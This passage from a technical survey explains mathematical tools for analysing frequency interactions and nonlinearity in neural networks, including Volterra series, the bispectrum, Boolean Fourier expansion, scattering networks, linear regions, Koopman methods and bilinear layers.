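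Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, reduce the number of parameters in another way. They write the part of order r as a sum of terms γ · (w · x)^r, with learned weights w and coefficient γ. With four such terms, a quadratic filter on 27 values needs 112 parameters instead of 729. On the UCF101 action-video dataset, their third-order network reached 90.0% accuracy with 12.2 million parameters, compared with 86.2% for an earlier Volterra network with 12.4 million. On ImageNet, replacing the convolutional layers of an existing network raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.6%.

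Such filters can be very small for some tasks. In *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, Tarafdar (2026) used 528 parameters to estimate atmospheric temperature from microwave measurements, with a typical error of 1.15 degrees.

An analyst can read the quadratic kernel of one of these layers directly from its weights, which is impossible with ReLU. This advantage shrinks in deeper networks, because the kernels of the whole network still grow as layers are added. We also can't infer from the accuracy of these networks which frequencies interact in a ReLU network.

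### The bispectrum

Phases can show whether a peak at frequency 8 is a harmonic of a wave at 4 or a separate wave. Squaring a wave with phase θ gives

cos²(u + θ) = ½ + ½cos(2u + 2θ),

so the phase of the harmonic is always twice that of its source. A separate wave has no reason to follow this rule. The bispectrum tests the relation over many signals, such as one unit's activations on many texts of equal length:

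B(j, k) = average over signals of X(j) · X(k) · X̄(j + k),

where the bar marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase. Each product therefore has the phase of the wave at j, plus that of the wave at k, minus that of the wave at j + k. The table works this out for four signals with j = k = 4.

| Phase at 4 | Harmonic: phase at 8 | Phase of the product | Separate wave: phase at 8 | Phase of the product |
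|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 90° | 180° | 0° | 270° | 270° |
| 180° | 0° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 270° | 180° | 0° | 90° | 90° |

For the harmonic, all four products point in the same direction, so their average is large, while for the separate wave they cancel. The power spectrum can be the same in both cases.

To remove the effect of amplitude, one usually calculates the squared bicoherence,

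b² = |B(j, k)|² / (average of |X(j) · X(k)|² · average of |X(j + k)|²),

which lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for the harmonic in the table and 0 for the separate wave. If the input amplitudes are constant and the peak at 8 is half harmonic and half separate wave by power, b² is ½. Unrelated phases give a value of about 1/M on average over M signals, so a single signal always gives 1 and 100 signals give a baseline of 0.01.

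A high b² shows that the waves are related, but not which layer related them. An earlier layer may have created the harmonic, or it may have been in the data, since edges in a photograph consist of waves with aligned phases. Calculating b² before and after the activation function helps locate the source. A convolution of a single map doesn't change b², because the fixed gain it applies to each wave cancels out. A rise across the activation function therefore suggests that the function related the waves. This comparison would matter in the modular-addition networks of Yip and colleagues, where a related wave at the doubled frequency was already present before the ReLU.

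The bispectrum also misses some interactions. Without a bias, tanh turns a single wave into odd harmonics only. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so every product in the bispectrum is zero. Detecting a third harmonic requires a version with four waves, which takes more computation. Even the ordinary bispectrum has 16,384 distinct pairs for a list of 512 entries, compared with 256 nonzero frequencies in the power spectrum. If each pair is tested at a 1% significance level, about 160 would appear significant by chance.

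### The Boolean Fourier expansion

Spectra computed along the units of a layer depend on the arbitrary order of the units. The Boolean Fourier expansion avoids this by giving each unit its own axis with only two positions, on (1) and off (−1). A list of two entries has just two waves, 1, 1 and 1, −1. With n units, the waves are products of these, one for each subset S of the units:

f(x) = sum over S of f̂(S) · (product of x_i for all i in S).

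The coefficient f̂(S) is the average, over all 2ⁿ patterns, of f(x) times the product for S. Reordering the units only renames the subsets. Two logical functions show what the coefficients mean:

| Units that are on | x₁x₂ | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the first | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Only the second | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For AND, multiplying the output by x₁x₂ gives 1, 1, 1, −1, with an average of ½. The other coefficients follow in the same way:

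AND = ½ · (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂), and XOR = −x₁x₂.

The squared coefficients add up to 1 in both cases, by Parseval's theorem. AND has equal power on the constant, each of the two units and their interaction. XOR has all its power on the interaction, so an analyst who correlated each unit with the output separately would conclude that neither matters.

### Activation Spectroscopy

A layer of 512 units has about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, each with its own coefficient, which is too many to calculate. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, search for the large coefficients. They record which units in a layer are on for each input and treat an output logit as a function of that pattern. Their search adapts the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which uses random sampling to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in a family of subsets.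 The algorithm repeatedly splits the subsets by whether they contain a given unit, and discards any family whose sum is below a threshold.

Most of the 2ⁿ patterns never occur in a real network, and its output on them would reveal little about its normal behaviour. Reing and colleagues therefore set the function to zero for every pattern the data do not produce. This creates a new problem, which they illustrate with five units and four patterns. The first two units take every combination of on and off. The third and fourth are on when the first two match and off when they differ, and the fifth is always on. The output is 1 when the first two match and −1 when they differ.

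The output therefore equals each of x₃, x₄, x₁x₂ and the product of all five units. Eight of the 32 subsets have the same coefficient, 1/8, and an analyst might mistakenly report a five-way interaction. The search therefore rejects a unit if it duplicates a combination of units already in the subset. This keeps the description simple, but only changing the units one at a time can reveal whether the network uses x₃ or x₄.

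Reing and colleagues tested Activation Spectroscopy on a four-bit function whose true input importances were known, and compared its ranking of the inputs with those of eight standard attribution methods. On a trained network, it matched the true importances exactly, while the others had errors of 0.03 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other methods also gave importance to an extra input that was always 1 and so carried no information. With this input, their errors rose to between 0.17 and 0.48, while Activation Spectroscopy still made no error. With 96 inputs of random noise and 50 samples, it found only the largest coefficients reliably, and its error of 0.19 was not far below the 0.25 of the best alternative.

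The team varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, in an MNIST classifier. More dropout led to smaller subsets and more redundant units. Both effects are expected, because a network trained this way cannot rely on many units being active together.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. The team found subsets of up to four units in layer 10 of a RoBERTa model that classifies emotions in text, then set active units in these subsets to zero and inactive ones to their average value. In 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, changing at least one subset altered the model's answer. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would show how unusual this is. In one sentence, changing unit 700 altered the answer, but changing units 436, 700 and 744 together did not, so the units interact. However, changing single units and changing the group gave different results in only 0.96%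 of cases, which suggests that such interactions rarely affected the answer.

Reducing each activation to on or off also discards its size. The team found that each on-off pattern in their experiments came from only one vector of activations, and concluded that little information was lost. But in a large layer, nearly every input may produce its own pattern, in which case they would have found the same thing even if the sizes mattered a lot.

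### Interactions between words

The same expansion can describe how a language model's output depends on the words of its input. Let x_i be 1 if word i is present and −1 if it has been removed. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a review containing "not bad" at 0.6, at −0.8 without "not", at −0.2 without "bad", and at 0 without either word. With x₁ for "not" and x₂ for "bad", the expansion is

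f = −0.1 + 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂.

The word "bad" has no coefficient of its own. It has an effect only through its interaction with "not", and scoring each word separately would hide that interaction.

A prompt of 20 words has about a million subsets, and one of 100 words has about 10³⁰. The approach is therefore practical only if a few coefficients hold most of the power and a sparse search can find them from a limited number of altered prompts. Most texts with words missing are also unlike anything the model normally receives, which is the difficulty Reing and colleagues tried to avoid.

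### Scattering networks

The methods so far try to describe interactions in a given network. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, instead chose the filters and the nonlinear step so that they could prove how the whole network behaves. A scattering network repeats three operations:

1. Convolve the image with wavelets, each of which responds to one band of frequencies and one direction.
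2. Take the modulus, which is the distance of each complex value from zero.
3. Average the result over a region to produce an output, and also pass the unaveraged result to the next layer.

The first layer's outputs have the form |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ and the second layer's have the form ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ, where ∗ is convolution, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, and φ is the averaging filter. Only the classifier that receives these outputs is learned.

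The wavelets are complex and respond almost only to positive frequencies, so the modulus moves energy downwards. Suppose a wavelet passes two waves, z = e^(10it) + e^(12it). The squared modulus is z times its conjugate. The conjugate has frequencies of −10 and −12, so the product contains only a constant and the difference frequency, 2. Taking the square root adds multiples of 2, but they are weak:

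|z| = 2|cos t| = 1.27 + 0.85cos 2t − 0.17cos 4t + ...

The constant now has 81% of the power and the wave at 2 has 18%. ReLU applied to cos 10t + cos 12t also creates a wave at 2, but it keeps the waves at 10 and 12 and adds one at 22. The shift to lower frequencies depends on using complex wavelets. Bruna and Mallat point out that with real wavelets, the modulus has a corner at every zero crossing, which produces high frequencies, as the corner in ReLU does.

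Because the energy moves to lower frequencies, the averages from the first few layers capture nearly all of it. On photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset, with averages over the largest regions tested, the first layer's outputs contained 73% of the energy, the second layer's 22% and the third layer's 3.6%. A network with six directions, seven scales and two layers produces only 799 outputs when it averages over the whole image.

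The second layer of a scattering transform captures interactions between frequencies that a power spectrum omits. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with random noise that had the same power spectrum. In the first layer, the distance between the two was equal to the noise's normal variation, so that layer did not distinguish them. In the second layer, the distance was five times the normal variation.

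### The stability theorem and its limits

The size of a Fourier coefficient does not change when an image shifts, but it can change completely when the image stretches. A 1% stretch turns a wave of 10 cycles into one of 9.9, which barely affects the DFT, but it turns a wave of 200 cycles into one of 198, which is two entries away in the DFT. Wavelets avoid this because their bands widen in proportion to their frequency, so the stretch leaves each wave in its original band.

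*The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* gives Mallat's theorem in full. The 2026 paper describes a deformation by the distance τ that each point moves. If τ changes by less than ½ per unit of distance, the change in the network's outputs is at most

C · (|τ|/R + max(|log R|, 1) · |τ′| + |τ″|) · (sum over layers of the size of their signals),

where R is the width of the averaging region, C is a constant, and |τ|, |τ′| and |τ″| are the largest values of the displacement and its first and second derivatives. A shift has no derivatives, so its effect shrinks as the averaging region grows. A uniform stretch of 1% has |τ′| = 0.01. The theorem guarantees that small deformations have proportionally small effects, but only for inputs for which the sum over layers is finite.

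This guarantee can fail if the frequency bands are thinner than those of wavelets, as they are for the curvelets used to represent edges. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* proves that arbitrarily small smooth deformations can then move energy from one band to the next, changing the first layer's output by at least a fixed amount. The same problem appears in the filters before any modulus, so the nonlinear step does not cause it. Stability returns if the input has limited high-frequency content, and thinner bands require a stricter limit.

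How fast energy flows downward also depends on the input. *Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei, 2017) proves that, for broad families of wavelets, eight layers are enough to capture 95% of the energy of inputs with no frequencies above a fixed limit. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* cites a later result showing that the flow can be arbitrarily slow without such a limit.

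Wiatowski and colleagues also allow learned filters, provided they are high-pass and respond only to frequencies on one side of zero. Ordinary training enforces neither condition. Subel and colleagues found many low-pass kernels in their turbulence network, and the kernels in most image classifiers are real, so they respond equally to positive and negative frequencies. These networks also use ReLU, which moves energy to higher frequencies as well as lower ones, and each layer mixes many feature maps.

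The outputs of a scattering network are also guaranteed never to differ by more than its inputs do. A trained network can amplify differences, which is one way a faint adversarial pattern can change its answer. The theorems therefore prove that a deep nonlinear network can be stable without learning its filters, but not that a trained classifier is stable for the same reason.

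## Alternatives that replace the frequency basis

The expansions in the last section use waves or products of inputs as their terms and account for interactions between them. Other methods describe a nonlinear layer without waves. One can list the regions of input space where a ReLU network is linear, look for coordinates in which a nonlinear map becomes linear, fit one matrix to what a layer does on average, or build networks from layers that are easier to analyse.

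### Linear regions

A network with one input and three ReLU units can compute

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

This is the triangular bump whose Fourier transform we derived earlier. The units switch on at x = 0, 1 and 2. Between neighboring points, the same units stay active, so the output is a straight line.

| Input | Active units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | First | x |
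| 1 to 2 | First and second | 2 − x |
| Above 2 | All three | 0 |

The weights of the active units give each line exactly. For x between 1 and 2, the slope is 1 − 2 = −1 and the constant is −2 · (−1) = 2. In a deeper network, setting the inactive units to zero and multiplying the layers' matrices together gives an affine map, f(x) = Ax + b. With many inputs, the regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides.

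Superposition holds for any change that keeps the input within a region. But ReLU still switches off units at some positions but not others, as in the turbulence networks, so the map can mix frequencies even if every weight matrix is a convolution.

Balestriero and Baraniuk's (2018) spline theory of deep networks extended this description to layers such as max pooling, which also take the largest of several affine functions. In a classifier, each row of A acts as a template for one class, and the class's score is the dot product of its template with the image, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk improved accuracy by adding a training penalty that pushes the templates of different classes towards being perpendicular. The templates are not always easy to interpret, however. Each one is the gradient of a class score, so it can look as grainy as the gradient images in an earlier section,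 and it can change whenever the image crosses into another region.

### The polytope lens

Many interpretability researchers describe a network's features as directions in activation space, but one direction often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using groups of neighbouring polytopes instead. A direction is an incomplete description because a nonlinear layer can treat weak and strong activations along it differently. In the bump network, the inputs 0.5 and 3 lie in the same direction from zero, but their outputs are 0.5 and 0.

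Black and colleagues found regions of activation space that each had a single meaning, in both image classifiers and language models. They also found that polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The second result is more specific to the theory, because similar activations could form meaningful groups even if polytope boundaries didn't matter.

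Later studies support part of this account. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that late in training the boundaries move away from the training examples and gather near the classifier's decision boundary. However, Janiak and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to the activations barely affect a language model's output, and these regions appeared to be much larger than polytopes. A model may therefore behave almost identically across many polytopes, in which case listing them separately would make its behaviour look more complicated than it is.

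The method is also exact only for piecewise-linear networks. A smooth activation function has no sharp boundary at which a unit switches on, so the analyst has to choose one.

### Too many regions to list

Three units have eight possible on-off patterns, but only four occur in the bump network, because three points divide a line into four parts. More inputs allow more patterns. A layer of 512 ReLU units that receives the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can produce all 2^512 (about 10^154) patterns. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so nearly every image could lie in its own region.

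Depth can multiply the regions too. Let t(x) = f(2x), which rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. Applying t to its own output gives two bumps, and each further application doubles the number of bumps. Ten such layers contain 30 units and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 regions, while a single layer of 30 units divides the whole line into at most 31.

Most networks do not reach this maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that the average number of patterns at initialisation is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. With one input, the average therefore grows no faster than in proportion to the number of units. For a network with 784 inputs, the limit is too high to be useful.

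An analyst can therefore describe the network exactly around one input, but has to group regions to describe it as a whole. The affine maps don't determine which groups are meaningful.

### Making a nonlinear map linear

Koopman methods, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, try to find one linear description for all inputs. They follow functions of a system's state instead of the state itself. If F maps each state s to the next, the Koopman operator K maps each function φ to

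(Kφ)(s) = φ(F(s)).

K is linear even if F is not, because composing the sum of two functions with F gives the same result as composing each function with F and then adding. But K acts on infinitely many functions, and a computer can only work with a finite list of them.

For some maps a short list is enough. Consider

x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x²,

where the primes mark the next step. No matrix acting on x and y can do this. The states (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are opposites, so a matrix would have to give them opposite values of y′, but both give y′ = 4.

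Now add z = x² as a third coordinate. Since x shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at every step, z shrinks by 0.81, and the system becomes

x′ = 0.9x, y′ = 0.5y + z, z′ = 0.81z.

This system is exactly linear. Starting from x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4, the first step gives x = 1.8, y = 4 and z = 3.24, and the second gives x = 1.62, y = 5.24 and z = 2.62. The x and y values match those from the original equations. The system's matrix has eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenvalue 0.5 belongs to the combination y − x²/0.31, which halves at every step although y itself rises at first.

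*Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) describes Koopman theory as a nonlinear counterpart of Fourier analysis. The two agree when the map is a shift by one sample. Shifting the wave e^(iωn) multiplies it by e^(iω), so waves are eigenfunctions of the shift. For other maps, the eigenfunctions can have other shapes, and their eigenvalues give a rate of growth or decay as well as a rate of rotation.

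The example works because the list of functions is closed, meaning that the next value of each function is a weighted sum of functions already on the list. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that this condition can fail. If the first equation were x′ = 0.9x + 0.1x², the next value of x² would be 0.81x² + 0.18x³ + 0.01x⁴. Adding x³ and x⁴ to the list would then require still higher powers, without end.

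In extended dynamic mode decomposition, researchers choose a list of functions (the dictionary), evaluate them on many pairs of successive states, and find the best-fitting matrix by least squares. Plain dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) uses only the coordinates of the state. The fitted matrix depends on the basis, as *Intrinsic Structure* notes, so its individual entries have no fixed meaning, but its eigenvalues stay the same after a change of basis.

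### Replacing trained layers with a matrix

Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, replaced all the nonlinear layers of a small MNIST classifier. The network reduces each image linearly to 20 values, passes them through four ReLU layers of 20 units each, and computes the scores with a final linear layer. In place of the ReLU layers, they fitted a matrix that predicts the activations after the fourth one from a dictionary of functions of the 20 values. The table gives the classification accuracy and the average error in the predicted activations.

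| Dictionary | Functions | Accuracy | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and single values | 21 | 79.7% | 6.62 |
| Products of up to two values | 231 | 93.5% | 3.23 |
| Products of up to three values | 1,771 | 95.7% | 2.00 |
| Gaussian functions | 231 | 94.7% | 2.38 |
| Gaussian functions | 1,771 | 96.0% | 1.32 |
| Original network | | 95.6% | |

The task therefore needs some nonlinearity, but products of two values supply most of it. The largest dictionaries match the network's accuracy but not its activations, so accuracy is weak evidence that the matrix reproduces the original computation. Sugishita and colleagues show examples where several predicted activations are clearly wrong but the answer is right, because only the largest of the ten scores matters. They also fitted the matrix only to training images that the network had classified correctly, which could help it avoid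 some of the network's mistakes.

The matrix is not a simpler description either. With 1,771 functions and 20 outputs, it has 35,420 entries, while the four layers it replaces have 1,600 weights. The dictionary also grows quickly. Allowing each of the 20 values any power from zero to four gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, functions, so Sugishita and colleagues needed a compressed tensor format. They found that about ten singular values were enough to approximate the replaced layers, which may reflect the ten digit classes.

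Kimura and Ohkubo (2026) note in a follow-up, *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, that least squares suits classification poorly. They instead train the matrix on the network's final outputs and the correct labels, which gave better accuracy than least squares on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing. Their aim is efficient optical hardware. The method no longer uses the hidden layers, so the matrix can't show how the network reached its outputs.

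### Whether the added coordinates explain anything

Any function becomes linear if its own output is one of the coordinates. For example, ReLU(h) = ½h + ½|h| is linear in h and |h|, but |h| is itself a nonlinear function of h. A linear fit is therefore informative only if the added coordinates are easier to understand than the layer.

Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) illustrate the problem in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*. They replaced one hidden layer at a time. The Yin-Yang task is to decide which half of the yin-yang symbol contains a given point.

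| Layer replaced | Yin-Yang accuracy | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| First | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Second | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| Third | 97.3% | 95.8% |

To obtain enough coordinates, Aswani and colleagues inserted ten new ReLU layers before the layer in question and trained them without noticeably changing the network's outputs. They then stacked the activations from successive layers and fitted a linear operator to predict the next ones. Without stacking, accuracy for the third MNIST layer fell from 95.8% to 28.2%. The linear operator can replace one ReLU layer, but the method requires ten additional ReLU layers. They leave the interpretation of the operator's eigenvalues and modes to future work.

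One can also learn the coordinates. The "deep Koopman" methods reviewed in *Koopman operator theory* (2026) train an encoder, a matrix and a decoder together so that the encoded state evolves linearly. *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* (Aswani and Jabari, 2026) applies this idea to the activations of a trained network, partly because a linear system is easier to edit. But the encoder is a nonlinear network, so its coordinates need an explanation too.

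The eigenvalues have a clear meaning only if a system applies the same map repeatedly. An ordinary classifier applies each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. Sugishita and colleagues predict the last hidden layer directly from the first, which amounts to fitting a polynomial or a sum of Gaussians, much like the polynomial fits in the last section.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reuses its weights at every step of a sequence, so it fits Koopman theory better. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, studied one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They fitted a matrix that uses the network's 256 current hidden activations to predict their values after the next word. They added no nonlinear functions of the activations, so each eigenvector of the matrix corresponds to a direction in the network's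 activation space.

Four eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99. Activations along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ fall to 1% of their size after log(0.01)/log|λ| steps, which is at least about 800 words for each of the four. Two of the eigenvectors responded to positive words such as "amazing" and two to negative words such as "mess". Another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad". Naiman and Azencot kept only the activations along one pair or the other and passed them to the network's output layer. The two pairs gave opposite answers on every review in a batch of 64, which links these directions to the network's decision as well as to the words.

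One pair of eigenvalues is complex, 0.9942 ± 0.0035i, which would normally indicate an oscillation. Its period would be about 1,800 words, but the reviews in the analysis were only 1,000 tokens long, including padding, so the data do not contain a full cycle.

When the matrix's predictions replaced the network's activations, over 99% of the network's classifications stayed the same. For a second network, which detects abnormal heartbeats, over 97% did. These figures are less impressive than they look, because Naiman and Azencot predicted every state from the true state one step earlier. The matrix also doesn't receive the next word, so it cannot predict how that word will change the state. It can still do well because the activations change slowly, and they may hardly change at all during padding. A necessary baseline is to copy the previous state.

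Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) with control is a standard way to include the input that plain DMD leaves out. It fits a second matrix for the input. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it to approximate a trained LSTM.

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) treated the layers of Qwen2.5-3B as steps and fitted one matrix per topic, across all 36 layers, to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's. The average error on five topics was 19.0% of the size of the next layer's activations, compared with 24.5% for the baseline of copying the previous layer. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from the residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward. Adding nonlinear coordinates through a Gaussian kernel raised the error to at least 64%.

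The fit was very good in the middle layers but failed at the first layer and was weaker at the last. The matrices also differed by topic. When they were compared by their 50 strongest modes, a topic's nearest neighbour was in the same broad category 72% of the time, versus 24% by chance. Kayal and Dashti did not test whether the average activations for each topic would do as well. They also did not change the activations along the modes to see whether the model relies on them, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

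### One matrix per layer

A cruder method fits a separate matrix to each layer and computes its singular values. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the best-fitting matrix equals the average of the matrices A from all the linear regions, weighted by how often inputs fall in each. For a single ReLU unit, the slope is 1 in the active region and 0 in the other, so the best-fitting slope equals the fraction of inputs that activate the unit. This slope therefore depends on the data. For inputs with standard deviation 1, it is 0.5 if their mean is 0 and 0.16 if their mean is −1.

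An average can also hide what a layer does. If the inputs to the bump network are spread symmetrically around x = 1, the rising and falling slopes cancel, and the best-fitting line is flat. Its only singular value is zero, the same as for a network whose output is constant.

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fitted such matrices to four language models. Their main measure is the effective rank, the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest. In GPT-2, whose layers have 768 dimensions, it was 740 in layer 1, fell to 323 in layer 3 and rose to 756 in layer 11. The other two text-generating models showed similar patterns, but the rank stayed high throughout RoBERTa, which fills in masked words. The researchers interpret the fall as a stage in which text-generating models compress information.

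The size of this fall depends on the threshold. The effective rank of layer 3 ranged from 64, with a threshold of a tenth of the largest singular value, to 507, with a threshold of 10⁻⁸, while the effective rank of the first two layers hardly changed. Fu, Liao and colleagues also fitted matrices after converting the activations into random cosine features, which can capture some nonlinearity. With these features, the effective rank stayed high in every layer, so the compression is a property of the linear fit and may not describe the full layer. The effective rank also rose from 49 to 4,725 as they increased the number of features from 50 to 10,000.

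The evidence that the linear part dominates also has a problem. Fu, Liao and colleagues define the residual as the proportion of a layer's output that the matrix can't explain. A least-squares fit to centred activations cannot leave a residual above 1, because a matrix of zeros would leave exactly 1. The published values for GPT-2 run from 8.9 to 38.4, so they must measure something else and cannot show how well the matrices fit. Fu, Liao and colleagues also state that the singular values do not directly show what the patterns mean.

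### Bilinear layers

The methods so far approximate a network that already exists or describe it piece by piece. Bilinear layers change the architecture to make the analysis exact. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them, without an activation function:

g_i(x) = (w_i · x)(v_i · x).

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, shows that one can describe such a layer completely with a three-dimensional table of numbers. Choosing one output, or any weighted sum of outputs with weights u_i, turns this table into a symmetric matrix:

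sum over i of u_i · g_i(x) = xᵀBx, where B = ½ · sum over i of u_i · (w_i v_iᵀ + v_i w_iᵀ).

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_j with real eigenvalues λ_j, so the output is

xᵀBx = sum over j of λ_j · (e_j · x)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. It raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. For example, the product x₁x₂ has the matrix with rows 0, ½ and ½, 0. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which gives

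x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If each input is 1 or −1, the first pattern responds when they agree and the second when they differ. XOR, from the last section, is the negative of this output, so its eigenvectors show directly that it compares the two inputs. cos(w(a + b)) equals cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, which is also a quadratic form, in the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Two bilinear units can therefore compute it exactly, without producing harmonics that other neurons have to cancel.

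Along a text, both weighted sums in a bilinear layer contain only the input's frequencies, so their product can at most double the highest one, as squaring does. A stack of L bilinear layers can therefore raise a top frequency of M to at most 2^L · M. This limit doesn't apply to a whole transformer, because attention and normalisation can add other frequencies.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks with bilinear layers and calculated eigenvectors from their weights. In image classifiers, a few eigenvectors accounted for much of the computation, and many showed recognisable parts of digits or clothes. The team used them to detect overfitting and to design adversarial patterns that changed the classifiers' answers. These patterns are the stronger evidence, because they test a prediction from the weights against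 the network's behaviour. In a small language model, the team found a circuit in which a negation reverses the sentiment of the word after it.

The analysis requires choosing an output direction first, which is easy for a classifier with ten classes but harder in the middle of a language model. The eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but the features the network uses may not be. Depth also complicates the description, because two bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree four, which has no equally simple set of eigenvectors.

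Using bilinear layers appears to reduce performance only slightly. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several layers in a language model with the same number of parameters. The log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU, the type of layer in Llama. The bilinear model's perplexity was therefore about 3% lower than the ReLU model's and 1% higher than the SwiGLU model's. The model was fairly small, so the difference could change with scale. The larger practical drawback is that one has to train or retrain a model with bilinear layers, because its eigenvectors do not explain an existing model with other layers.

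### Choosing a tool

The table includes the methods from the last section.

| Question | Tool | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which input frequencies combine to give an output frequency? | Volterra series | The number of coefficients grows quickly with order and layer width |
| Is a peak a harmonic or a separate wave? | Bispectrum | Needs many signals, and misses odd harmonics |
| Which combinations of units or words affect the output? | Boolean Fourier expansion | Practical only if few coefficients are large |
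| Can a deep network be provably stable to small deformations? | Scattering network | The proof does not cover ordinary trained networks |
| What exactly does a ReLU network compute near one input? | Linear regions | Too many regions to describe the whole network |
| Which patterns persist, fade or oscillate as a network repeats a step? | Koopman methods | The added coordinates may be as hard to interpret as the network |
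| What does a layer do on average for a given dataset? | One fitted matrix per layer | Opposite effects can cancel |
| Which input patterns determine an output, judging from the weights alone? | Bilinear layers | Requires a network trained with these layers |
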